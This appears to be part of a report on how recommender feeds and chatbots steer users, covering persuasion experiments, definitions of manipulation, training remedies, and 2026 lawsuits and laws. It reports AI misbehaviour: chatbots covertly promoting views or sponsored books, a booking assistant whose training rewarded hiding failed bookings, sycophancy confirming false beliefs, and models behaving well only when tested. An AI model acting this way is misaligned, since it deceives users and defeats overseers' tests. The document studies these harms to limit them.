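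The field experiment is the best evidence so far on ordinary use. Given its results, a quiet change to a chatbot's instructions is unlikely to transform public opinion on a single issue within weeks. The experiment is weaker evidence about what a company could do by using its training, home page and search results together for years. Small effects can also matter in a close election, and the estimate of 1 percentage point on the $1,500 question is too imprecise to show whether there was one. The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

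### Slanted suggestions and sponsored products

Reaching people is much less of a problem when their task brings up the subject. Someone who uses a writing assistant for an essay on the death penalty may see a suggestion with every sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The slant affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

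*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others, found the same in two further experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included standardised tests, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the change.

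This may be because people who accept a suggestion end up making the argument themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how writers with an AI assistant judge and develop its suggestions instead of searching their memories for ideas. But participants in these experiments were also assigned an issue to write about. Most people rarely write about the death penalty, and a slanted assistant has few opportunities to promote a view in an email about a meeting.

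Whenever users shop, a company has a chance to influence them, because they are asking what to choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books each picked a book from a real catalogue to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed the sponsored books near the top, and others talked to one of five leading chatbots.

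The detection score in the table's last column is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias score zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
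| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing the sponsored books first had little effect, since people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time. Active persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book compared with the search page, and the five chatbots were about equally effective. The warning and labels reduced that share by 5.7 points, which could be chance. Hiding the persuasion roughly halved the chatbot's advantage over the search page, so there was again a trade-off between influence and secrecy. But the hidden version still gained 18 points in a single conversation, compared with about one point from eight weeks of covert argument about basic income.

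Participants could swap their book for a dollar. Those a chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot and hardly at all in the search group. Some people apparently minded having been steered, even if they had liked the book.

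The stakes were low, however. Only about a third of participants preferred their book to a dollar, and people may be harder to steer when they spend their own money on something they care about. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were as good as the others on average and a persuaded reader lost little. Real sponsors pay to promote whatever earns them most, which may be a worse or more expensive product.

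## How reward hacking and influence differ from addiction

People are often unhappy with their addictions. They set time limits, delete apps and reinstall them, or ask casinos to ban them, and their complaints show that something is wrong. Someone whose tastes or beliefs have changed may have no complaints, which makes it much harder to tell whether a technology has harmed her. For example, when readers learned that a chatbot had steered them towards a sponsored book, few changed their minds about keeping it.

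### The three routes compared

| | Addiction | Reward hacking | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes in the person | Her habits and cravings | Anything that raises the score, such as her tastes, moods or standards | Her beliefs, attitudes and choices |
| What does the optimising | Usually a designer, though fixed odds can be enough | Training, or repeated tests that keep the best-scoring version | Whoever writes the message or the chatbot's instructions |
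| Whether it is tailored to her | It need not be | It can be, if the system can tell users apart | It can be, though this has added little so far |
| Whether she disowns the result | Often | Sometimes, but not if her standards have changed too | Seldom, unless she discovers a hidden aim |
| How to detect it | Ask her, and see whether she pays for limits | Randomly assign people to different systems | Randomly assign people to different messages, and read the instructions |
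| What would help | Limits, and designs that are easier to leave | A different reward | Disclosure, and outside testing |

A slot machine is almost purely a case of addiction, since the player's opinions are irrelevant to its purpose. But it also celebrates payouts smaller than the bet, which misleads players about how often they win and is a kind of influence. Casinos also keep the machines that earn the most, so over the years the industry selects designs for their effect on players.

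A ranked feed can involve addiction, reward hacking and influence together. Opening the app becomes a habit, training favours posts that get reactions, and many of those posts are other people's attempts to persuade. These attempts probably explain the shift in political views on X.

A chatbot trained on users' approval is mainly at risk of reward hacking, but its flattery can also convince people they were right in a quarrel, and they can find it hard to stop talking to it.

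An assistant with hidden instructions to promote basic income can influence users without needing a reward. Somebody chose the slant and wrote it down, so an employee or regulator can discover it by reading the instructions. If a company instead rewarded a shopping assistant for sales during training, the assistant might learn to talk people into purchases they soon regretted. It would be reward hacking by influencing users, and no written instruction would reveal this.

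### When people approve of the change

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wants that people endorse from wants they wish they did not have, and Franklin and colleagues apply this distinction to technology. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call it a guilty pleasure when someone enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. She likes the film but has a *meta-preference*, a preference about her own preferences, against liking it. Addiction often produces the same conflict more painfully, and the addicted person can tell a doctor or a researcher about it.

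A system can remove this conflict by changing the meta-preference as well. Suppose 100 of a feed's 1,000 users spend more time on it than they would like, and another 100 have come to enjoy angry political posts they would once have hated. If the company asks users whether they are happy with their feeds, only the 100 overusers say no. If the feed then persuades half of them that their time is well spent, satisfaction rises from 90% to 95%, although nobody spends less time on the feed.

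Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found some evidence of this problem when they used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a few dozen cases, users had apparently adopted false beliefs that Claude confirmed, such as conspiracy theories, and acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most of these users kept these beliefs. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more positive ratings than average to those in which they adopted false beliefs.

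Users who sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written often regretted it immediately. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". Ratings of such conversations were well below average, partly because the software used signs of regret to identify them. It also analysed each conversation separately, so it would have missed anyone who gave up a false belief a week later. The study can't show how many people stay content with beliefs that a chatbot has distorted, but it suggests that ratings are a poor way to find them.

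A randomised experiment in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence. Each of 1,092 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. About 91% of the theories were false. Yet people whom the chatbot had misled rated its arguments more highly (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and found it more collaborative, and they did not see it as significantly more biased. A company that trained on these ratings would have favoured the chatbot that misled people.

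The contrast with addiction is only a tendency. Some people with serious addictions deny having a problem, and some Twitter users disliked what the feed did to them. Chatbot use can also resemble addiction. Sharma and colleagues found users who kept returning to Claude compulsively after saying they meant to act independently.

### Other judgements to go by

If a person's present approval is unreliable, researchers could rely on what she wanted earlier. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender consider the answer. This approach suits addiction because people can often foresee the temptation and object to it in advance.

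It suits beliefs less well, because few people want to hold a particular opinion on nuclear power next year regardless of what they learn. People may also want to change their earlier tastes. Either Ashton or Franklin dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them, and a system that served only existing tastes wouldn't help with that change. And if someone has used feeds since childhood, the feeds may have helped form every adult judgement that person has.

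A randomised experiment can supply a partial substitute. The people in its comparison group resemble the users whom the system changed, but the system has not changed them. Researchers could describe the change to them and ask whether they would welcome it. If they objected while the changed users approved, the system might have altered the standard by which people judge the change. This would not prove the change was bad, since people who have never listened to opera might also object to spending their evenings on it.

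Another possibility is to ask what someone would think if she knew the relevant facts and had time to consider them. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) calls these conditions "semi-ideal" and defines an AI's statement as manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under them.

This test can work well for beliefs. After the conspiracy experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a persuasive AI rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. So people who had seemed content with their new belief were willing to give it up. But it's unclear how much of the fall came from reflection and how much from more persuasion by an AI.

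Facts are less useful when a person's tastes have changed. A woman who has come to enjoy angry political clips may learn exactly how her feed works and still enjoy them. Somebody also has to choose the conditions under which people reflect on their preferences. Theories of this kind usually imagine a calm, well-informed person under no pressure, but Franklin and colleagues point out that some people think their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. Treating their calm preferences as the real ones overrides their meta-preference about which preferences should count.

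People also have preferences about how they change. Someone may welcome learning and practice but object to subliminal messages, even if both would leave her with the same tastes. We can use these preferences to judge an influence without deciding whether the new tastes are good. For example, a supporter of basic income can object to an assistant that secretly promotes it.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender could ask permission before changing someone's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It would have to predict the effect of each recommendation, and if nearly every item changed the user slightly, it would ask constantly. They admit that a system could change a user's meta-preferences first and then get her consent to change her other preferences. They think meta-preferences are more stable, but nobody knows how much protection this gives. A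 month with a warm chatbot made people more interested in AI companionship, so at least some preferences about the future can change quickly. A company could reduce the problem by asking people about its methods before they first use its product, when the product can't yet have affected their answers.

### What counts as manipulation

People who object to a method of influence often call it manipulative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. But the misled participants in the conspiracy experiment also seemed to endorse their new beliefs, so a definition of manipulation needs to include the method used.

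*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. It may cost them money, but the deeper harm is to their autonomy, because they act on somebody else's plan while believing the decision is entirely their own.

Carroll and colleagues instead examine four features that a definition might include:

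- **Incentive:** the behaviour increases the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it had reasoned or planned how the behaviour would serve an objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm:** she ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a single definition because each feature causes difficulties. A system may have an incentive but never learn to act on it. A program that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change its pupils' beliefs, and would be useless if it didn't change them. Making organ donation the default takes advantage of people's inertia, but many people approve of the result. They are most confident about covertness, since influence that someone knows about and accepts seems to be persuasion.

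The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the simulated booking assistant that asked users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Its training rewarded it for hiding failed bookings, users could not tell why it was asking, and they ended up without a ticket. Its behavior therefore involved incentive, covertness and harm, and arguably intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. But Susser and colleagues, whom they quote, define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions. No person intended the assistant's question, so it may not be manipulation under that definition.

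Openly manipulative messages are a problem for the view that manipulation is a hidden influence. Character.AI's message to people who delete their accounts puts deliberate emotional pressure on them, but does so openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as common examples of manipulation, although the target usually notices them. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that a person who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has made her own decision, for a bad reason.

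Some philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which would include the message but leave out many tricks. Robert Noggle tries to cover both by arguing that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a false belief, an unjustified emotion or a moment of weak will. His account would also cover many addictive designs, because a feed that tempts someone to stay up against her better judgement induces a moment of weak will.

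The accounts also disagree about an assistant that secretly promotes basic income but uses only true and relevant facts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) would count this as manipulation because the assistant pursues an undisclosed objective that the user has no reason to suspect. Tarsney would not if the facts brought people closer to the choice they would make on informed reflection. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts influence as manipulation only if it circumvents or degrades people's capacity to reason, which a good argument doesn't do. A law based on the first view would ban the assistant outright, while a law based on either of the others would need somebody to check its arguments.

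### Manipulation without intentions

If manipulation requires a human intention, many of the systems people worry about can't be manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that this would exclude AI systems whose behaviour seems manipulative in every other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several replies from philosophers, including that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence by someone who disregards whether the method reveals good reasons to the target. A system that learns only from clicks would fit this definition because it takes no account of reasons.

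Ignoring intent altogether also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that tries out actions while learning and happens to take one that is covert, harmful and rewarded. If it never repeats the action, "manipulation" seems too strong a word. Their notion of intent doesn't require consciousness, and researchers could test for it by changing how a system's actions affect people and checking whether it adapts to keep its influence. The booking assistant's switch from lies to misleading questions looks like such an adaptation, but it came from training on filtered data, and the model may not have planned anything.

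Whether the system planned the effect makes little difference to the user, and the company behind it does have intentions. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that to be manipulative, a person need only want to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. A company that rewards a system for clicks and never checks how the system gets them fits that description.

### Whether any of this is new

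A sceptic could accept all of this and point out that tobacco companies did it long ago, without machine learning. They controlled the nicotine that made smokers crave cigarettes. They also spent decades persuading people that smoking was glamorous and that the evidence against it was weak, and many smokers approved of their own smoking.

Much of the difference between today's products and older addictive ones is one of degree. A company can test a change to a feed on millions of people within days, while a cigarette company had to wait for sales figures. Personalisation has so far made little difference to how much people like chatbots or are persuaded by them, though many people would call it the real novelty.

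A system can discover a way of changing people that nobody chose, which seems new. Tobacco executives recorded their decisions in memos, which lawyers eventually read in court. If a chatbot learns in training to flatter lonely people, there may be no similar record, because nobody needs to have decided that it should.

Teachers and friends also change what people want, usually without asking permission. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is a common and often harmless part of human life, and that romance may require some. It is also common to reward people for changing others, as schools do when they pay teachers. But pupils usually know roughly what a teacher is trying to achieve, and a friend who notices that she is doing harm has a reason to stop. A feed rewarded for clicks has no such check unless the company measures the harm. Still, some teachers indoctrinate and some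 friends are selfish, so a well-designed feed may be a better influence than a bad friend.

Teachers also disagree with one another. Suppose 1,000 teachers with equal-sized classes each shift their pupils' opinions by two points, half to the left and half to the right. The national average stays the same. If all the pupils instead use one chatbot that shifts them two points to the left, the average moves two points to the left. National broadcasters and large newspapers had this kind of reach before chatbots did, so this too is a difference of degree.

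Sceptics can also point to a long history of false alarms. In 1958, the year after Packard's book and Vicary's popcorn story, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man assailed by demons that made him crave silk shirts or chamber pots. The philosopher Robert Arrington replied that advertising very rarely manipulates people, and Michael Phillips later gathered a lot of evidence that its critics greatly overestimate its power. Costello and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are less gullible than most of us think and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones.

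This history is a good reason to ask for experiments before believing a new alarm, but the early warnings about cigarettes were correct. Experiments on chatbots now exist. Costello and colleagues found that people's resistance to weak arguments gave the truth only a limited advantage. On average, a chatbot changed people's beliefs about as much when it argued for a conspiracy theory as when it argued against one, although 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

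The sceptics have a stronger case about feeds, because nobody has yet shown a real recommender changing people's tastes to get more clicks.

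## Ways to limit steering: training goals, product design and law

Most remedies address only one of the ways a technology can steer its users. A time limit, for example, can help a woman who stays on her video feed later than she means to. But if the feed has also given her a taste for angry political clips, she will probably watch them until the limit cuts her off, and she would see no reason to limit them herself. A company can change what its system maximises or change other parts of the product, and courts and lawmakers can force it to do either.

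### Ranking by something other than engagement

A company can change a feed's goal by adding predicted survey answers to the ranking formula. In the earlier example, where a comment counted five times as much as a like, the photograph of a friend's dog scored 0.15 and the council row scored 0.19. Suppose a model trained on surveys predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the photograph worth her time, and a 30% chance for the row. If the company adds 0.2 times these chances to the scores, the photograph wins by 0.27 to 0.25, and it would win with any weight above about 0.13.

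Surveys can identify posts that people click on and then regret, so they are useful against overuse and some kinds of reward hacking. They are poor at detecting whether a feed has changed people's tastes, because people answer according to their new tastes. Ranking by stated preferences may also narrow a feed, as it possibly did in Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter.

Quality ratings by outsiders avoid this problem because they don't change with the user's tastes. For example, a ranking that added news from reliable sources had one of the clearest effects in Stray and colleagues' trial. But somebody has to decide which sources are reliable, and many users would not trust a platform or a government to do it.

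Limiting steering seems to reduce use more when more of a system's engagement comes from steering. Stray and colleagues' less divisive rankings changed daily use by less than half a minute in either direction. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a penalty on preference shifts cut engagement by about 30%, but the researchers had designed the simulated users so that changing their preferences raised engagement. If real feeds gain little engagement by changing people, such a penalty would hardly affect companies, but it would also achieve little.

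### Judging a chatbot's advice weeks later

Chatbot companies mostly train on judgements that people make straight after reading a reply. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that each company should offer at least one opt-in mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling him once that the other person is probably just busy does no harm. Repeating it over several weeks can keep him from facing the truth, but people who rate each reply on its own would not mark it down for that.

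They describe three kinds of training signal. One takes the least work and scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to see the other person's side. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. Another takes more work and uses a model to predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, so that every reply can earn a reward immediately. The third takes the most work. It compares whole conversations by how people feel about them later and favours those they regret less.

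One way to use such predictions, called *potential-based shaping*, is to reward each reply by the change in the predicted score. Suppose the model predicts a score of 5 out of 10 at the start, 4 after the first reply and 7 after the second. The third reply ends the conversation, which the user scores 8 two weeks later. The rewards for the three replies are 4 − 5 = −1, 7 − 4 = 3 and 8 − 7 = 1. The total is 3, which is the user's score minus the starting prediction. The chatbot can't affect the starting prediction, so it can raise the total only by raising the user's eventual score, however inaccurate the predictions in between are. If the company uses the model's last prediction instead of following up with the user, the chatbot may learn to produce conversations for which the model predicts too high a score.

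Even a real follow-up records only what the user thinks at that point. It would probably identify many of the people who regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, but it would miss those who had adopted a false belief and were still happy with it. A reward for low regret could even encourage a chatbot to leave more users in that position. This is the weakness of letting the user's final self judge, as in the example of Bob. Anderson and colleagues would also train for truthfulness and set explicit limits on manipulation, which should help more with false beliefs than with changed tastes.

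They report no trial of such a mode, but experiments on flattery give some idea of how much appeal it would lose. Added flattery explained only a small part of the higher ratings in Kirk and colleagues' study, and when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, 45% picked one that did not flatter them. Some people would evidently use a less flattering mode, but those who most need it may be among the other 55%, who would have no reason to switch it on.

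Follow-ups also raise a privacy problem, because a company would have to ask people how their relationships and decisions turned out. Anderson and colleagues reply that the questions can be voluntary and few, and that companies already train on engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking. But voluntary answers can mislead if people who improved are more likely to respond. If 100 users improve and 100 get worse, and 60 of those who improved and 20 of those who got worse answer the survey, the chatbot will appear to have helped 75% of its users.

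Another objection is that a chatbot trained for people's own good will be paternalistic. The proposal would let users choose the chatbot's role: a *concierge* that does what they ask, a *collaborator* that thinks a problem through with them, or a *coach* that challenges them. The chatbot would have to explain its disagreements briefly, and the user could overrule it. This answers much of the objection, but the researchers concede that defaults and labels would still influence which role people choose.

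### Limits, pauses and quieter phones

Product design can limit steering even if a system's goal stays the same. In August 2026, Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18 to settle claims by American states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, and only a parent can lift either. The apps will not send notifications from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours, and teenagers can choose a feed without personalisation. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, also describe prompts to pause and default settings that hide like counts.

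The best evidence on limits comes from an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which the option to set limits reduced use by 16%. Few people set limits on their own phones, and a default limit solves that problem. But the participants in the experiment were adults who chose their own limits. Teenagers who don't want a limit have a reason to get around it, for instance by claiming to be older, which is why the settlement also requires Meta to estimate users' ages.

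She can also open a different app. If she spends three hours a day on Instagram, the limit cuts that to two, but if she then spends 40 more minutes on TikTok, her total falls by only 20 minutes. The settlement partly allows for this. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms, Meta's limit will fall to one hour and its night block will run from 10 pm to 7 am. Roughly $5 billion of Meta's payments depends on the same condition, according to Bansal and Hendrix.

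Blocking notifications will do little for someone who opens the app out of boredom. Once she is in the app, autoplay and infinite scroll remove the points where a video or page would end and she might stop. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll. The prompts to pause may restore some of those stopping points, but a user can presumably dismiss a prompt more easily than she can get past a block.

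All of these measures suit people who want to stop. For people whose preferences have shifted, the most relevant provision is the feed without personalisation, but the evidence on it is discouraging. Chronological feeds did not detectably change political attitudes on Facebook and Instagram. On X, they did not undo the algorithm's effects, apparently because people still followed the accounts it had shown them. A teenager whose feed has led her to follow hundreds of angry accounts would still see their posts, but in chronological order.

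The usual design remedy for persuasion is a label or a warning. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, labels and a warning helped book buyers spot the promoted books but did not clearly stop them from choosing one. Warnings about slanted writing assistants did not prevent the assistants' effects. People seem to find it easier to notice a slant than to correct for it.

### Checking a chatbot after each update

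Outsiders can also send the same test messages to every new version of a chatbot and compare the replies. Anderson and colleagues want companies to run well-being tests of this kind after each major update and to publish how often the chatbot agrees, disagrees and refuses, and with whom. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update, so such a comparison might have given it a clear warning.

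Such an audit needs many messages. If a chatbot sides with the user in 50% of disputes before an update and 56% after it, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance if each figure comes from 1,000 different disputes, but it could easily be if each comes from 100.

The choice of test messages also matters. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained behaved harmfully mainly towards the few users who would reward it, and ordinary tests barely detected this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed more when they had a profile of the user, so an auditor with a blank account could miss sycophancy that regular users encounter every day. The hidden instructions in the basic income experiment took effect only when a conversation touched on related subjects. A model that predicts what its grader will reward could also behave well whenever it detects a test.

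Access to a company's internal data would help with some of this. Under the Meta settlement, an independent auditor can examine raw data and internal documents. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents and outside researchers couldn't judge whether the changes worked.

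### The Los Angeles verdict

Meta settled with the states five months after losing the first case of its kind to reach a verdict. In that case, a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. A 1996 law known as Section 230 generally protects American companies from liability for what other people post. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) explains that her lawyers therefore focused on design, particularly infinite scroll and autoplay.

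In March 2026, after a five-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment. iDrop News' *The Cost of a Like* reports that the jury held Meta responsible for 70% of the award and Google for 30%, which would be $4.2 million and $1.8 million.

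Both companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in early June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta gave notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. Meta says that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued at trial that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta's appeal was still pending in early November.

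Kaley's case was a *bellwether*, which a court tries first because it resembles many others. The Los Angeles court has grouped more than 3,000 cases, and a federal court in Oakland has a similar number. If every case in Los Angeles were worth $6 million, the total would be about $18 billion. If only one plaintiff in ten could win that much, it would be about $1.8 billion. Several more verdicts would help both sides judge which figure is more realistic, but the later cases in Los Angeles have produced none.

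| Case (2026) | Defendants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, March | Meta | Jury verdict with a penalty of $375 million, which Meta said it would appeal |
| Kaley, Los Angeles, March | Meta and YouTube | $6 million, under appeal |
| Second Los Angeles case, July | Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snap | Three companies settled, and the plaintiff dropped the case against Meta |
| States' case, Oakland, August | Meta | Settlement of up to about $17 billion |
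| Alabama, September | TikTok | Settlement of at least $100 million |
| Two teenagers, Los Angeles, autumn | Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snap | All four settled on confidential terms |

The two teenagers in the autumn case said that Snapchat's design had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Snap was the last of the four companies to settle. It did so on 2 November, in the week that opening statements were due.

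The Oakland settlement came days into a trial that *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes as the first test of consumer protection claims by 29 states. Meta denied the allegations. The judge approved the agreement on 26 August. Meta then had six months to change its products and ten years to pay, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). About $12 billion of the payment is guaranteed. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

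### Proving that a design caused a harm

Companies that settle social media addiction cases are not necessarily admitting that their products are addictive. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial* (Bansal, 2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson suggests that they may be settling cases they could have won. He thinks they have decent defences, especially that a plaintiff would struggle to show which feature harmed her, but that this point is hard to explain to a jury that dislikes them. Sarah Gardner, who runs a child safety organisation, thinks Snap settled because it feared what its internal documents would reveal. Both could be right, but the settlements are confidential, so it is hard to tell.

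Causation is hard to prove partly because of the arithmetic. Suppose 10 in 100 teenagers would become depressed without autoplay and 12 in 100 do with it. Ten of those 12 would have been depressed anyway, so if nothing else is known about a particular depressed teenager, the chance that autoplay caused her depression is 2 in 12, or 17%. On statistics alone, autoplay would have to more than double the rate to be the more likely explanation. A plaintiff can strengthen her case with evidence about her own life, such as when her symptoms began. The jury in Los Angeles also had to find only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, not the sole cause.

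A regulator can treat the same figures differently. Two extra cases per 100 teenagers would be 20,000 in a million, which is a good reason to change a design even if nobody can identify those 20,000. Experiments such as those on feeds and chatbots measure average effects, so their results are more useful for writing rules than for deciding who deserves compensation. But individual lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents.

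### Laws on manipulation, addictive design and companions

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely.

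The words "or effect" matter for reward hacking because a chatbot may learn a trick that nobody intended. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not have meant to cause the harm. But the condition about significant harm excludes many cases. An assistant that talks someone into a sponsored novel would almost certainly fall outside the ban, and one that quietly promotes basic income with true facts probably would too. A chatbot that encourages a user to take drugs is much more likely to be covered.

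The Digital Services Act is the main European law covering feeds. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this law with infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it. The Commission does not have to show that TikTok made any particular teenager ill, so it avoids much of the difficulty that plaintiffs face in Los Angeles.

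California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. An early version of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as in Skinner's experiments, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law deals mostly with deception and crises, and does little to regulate warm chatbots when the user is an adult who knows they are talking to an AI.

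China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI published in December 2025. The rules would bar companies from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and forbid companion services from obstructing users who want to leave. Inspectors could check for obstruction fairly easily by trying to end a conversation with a chatbot. The ban on certain design goals would be harder to enforce, because a company can reward long conversations without ever writing down that it wants dependent users.

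### Free expression and useful personalisation

Platforms and some civil libertarians object that ranking posts is a form of expression, like a newspaper's choice of front page. The US Supreme Court gave this view considerable support in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), but left open whether free-speech protection covers a feed that responds only to what users do. A company that presents its ranking as an automatic response to clicks may therefore have a weaker claim to that protection than one that says it is making editorial choices.

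Defenders of regulation reply that limits on autoplay or notifications apply regardless of a post's content. This is a good answer for most design rules, but design and content are not entirely separate. People don't scroll for hours through posts that bore them, so a plaintiff who blames infinite scroll is partly complaining about the posts she saw. Lawyers for Meta and YouTube repeatedly objected on these grounds during Kaley's trial. Time limits are also broad, since they cut teenagers off from news and friends as well as from the videos that keep them awake.

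Rules against persuasion carry a greater risk to free expression. A chatbot can use the same ability to spread a conspiracy theory or to talk people out of one, and a ban on changing minds would stop both. The European ban avoids this by covering only cases that involve both a manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm, but this allows a good deal of covert influence.

Restricting personalisation also has drawbacks. Facebook's chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, and someone who follows hundreds of accounts may miss the few posts she cares about. The European rules and the Meta settlement address this by requiring a choice of feeds, so anyone who wants personalisation can keep it. Chatbot users may have less to lose so far. In the four-week trial of warm and cold models, memory made no difference to how much people enjoyed the chatbot, though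 it is useful to someone who doesn't want to explain her medical history with every question.
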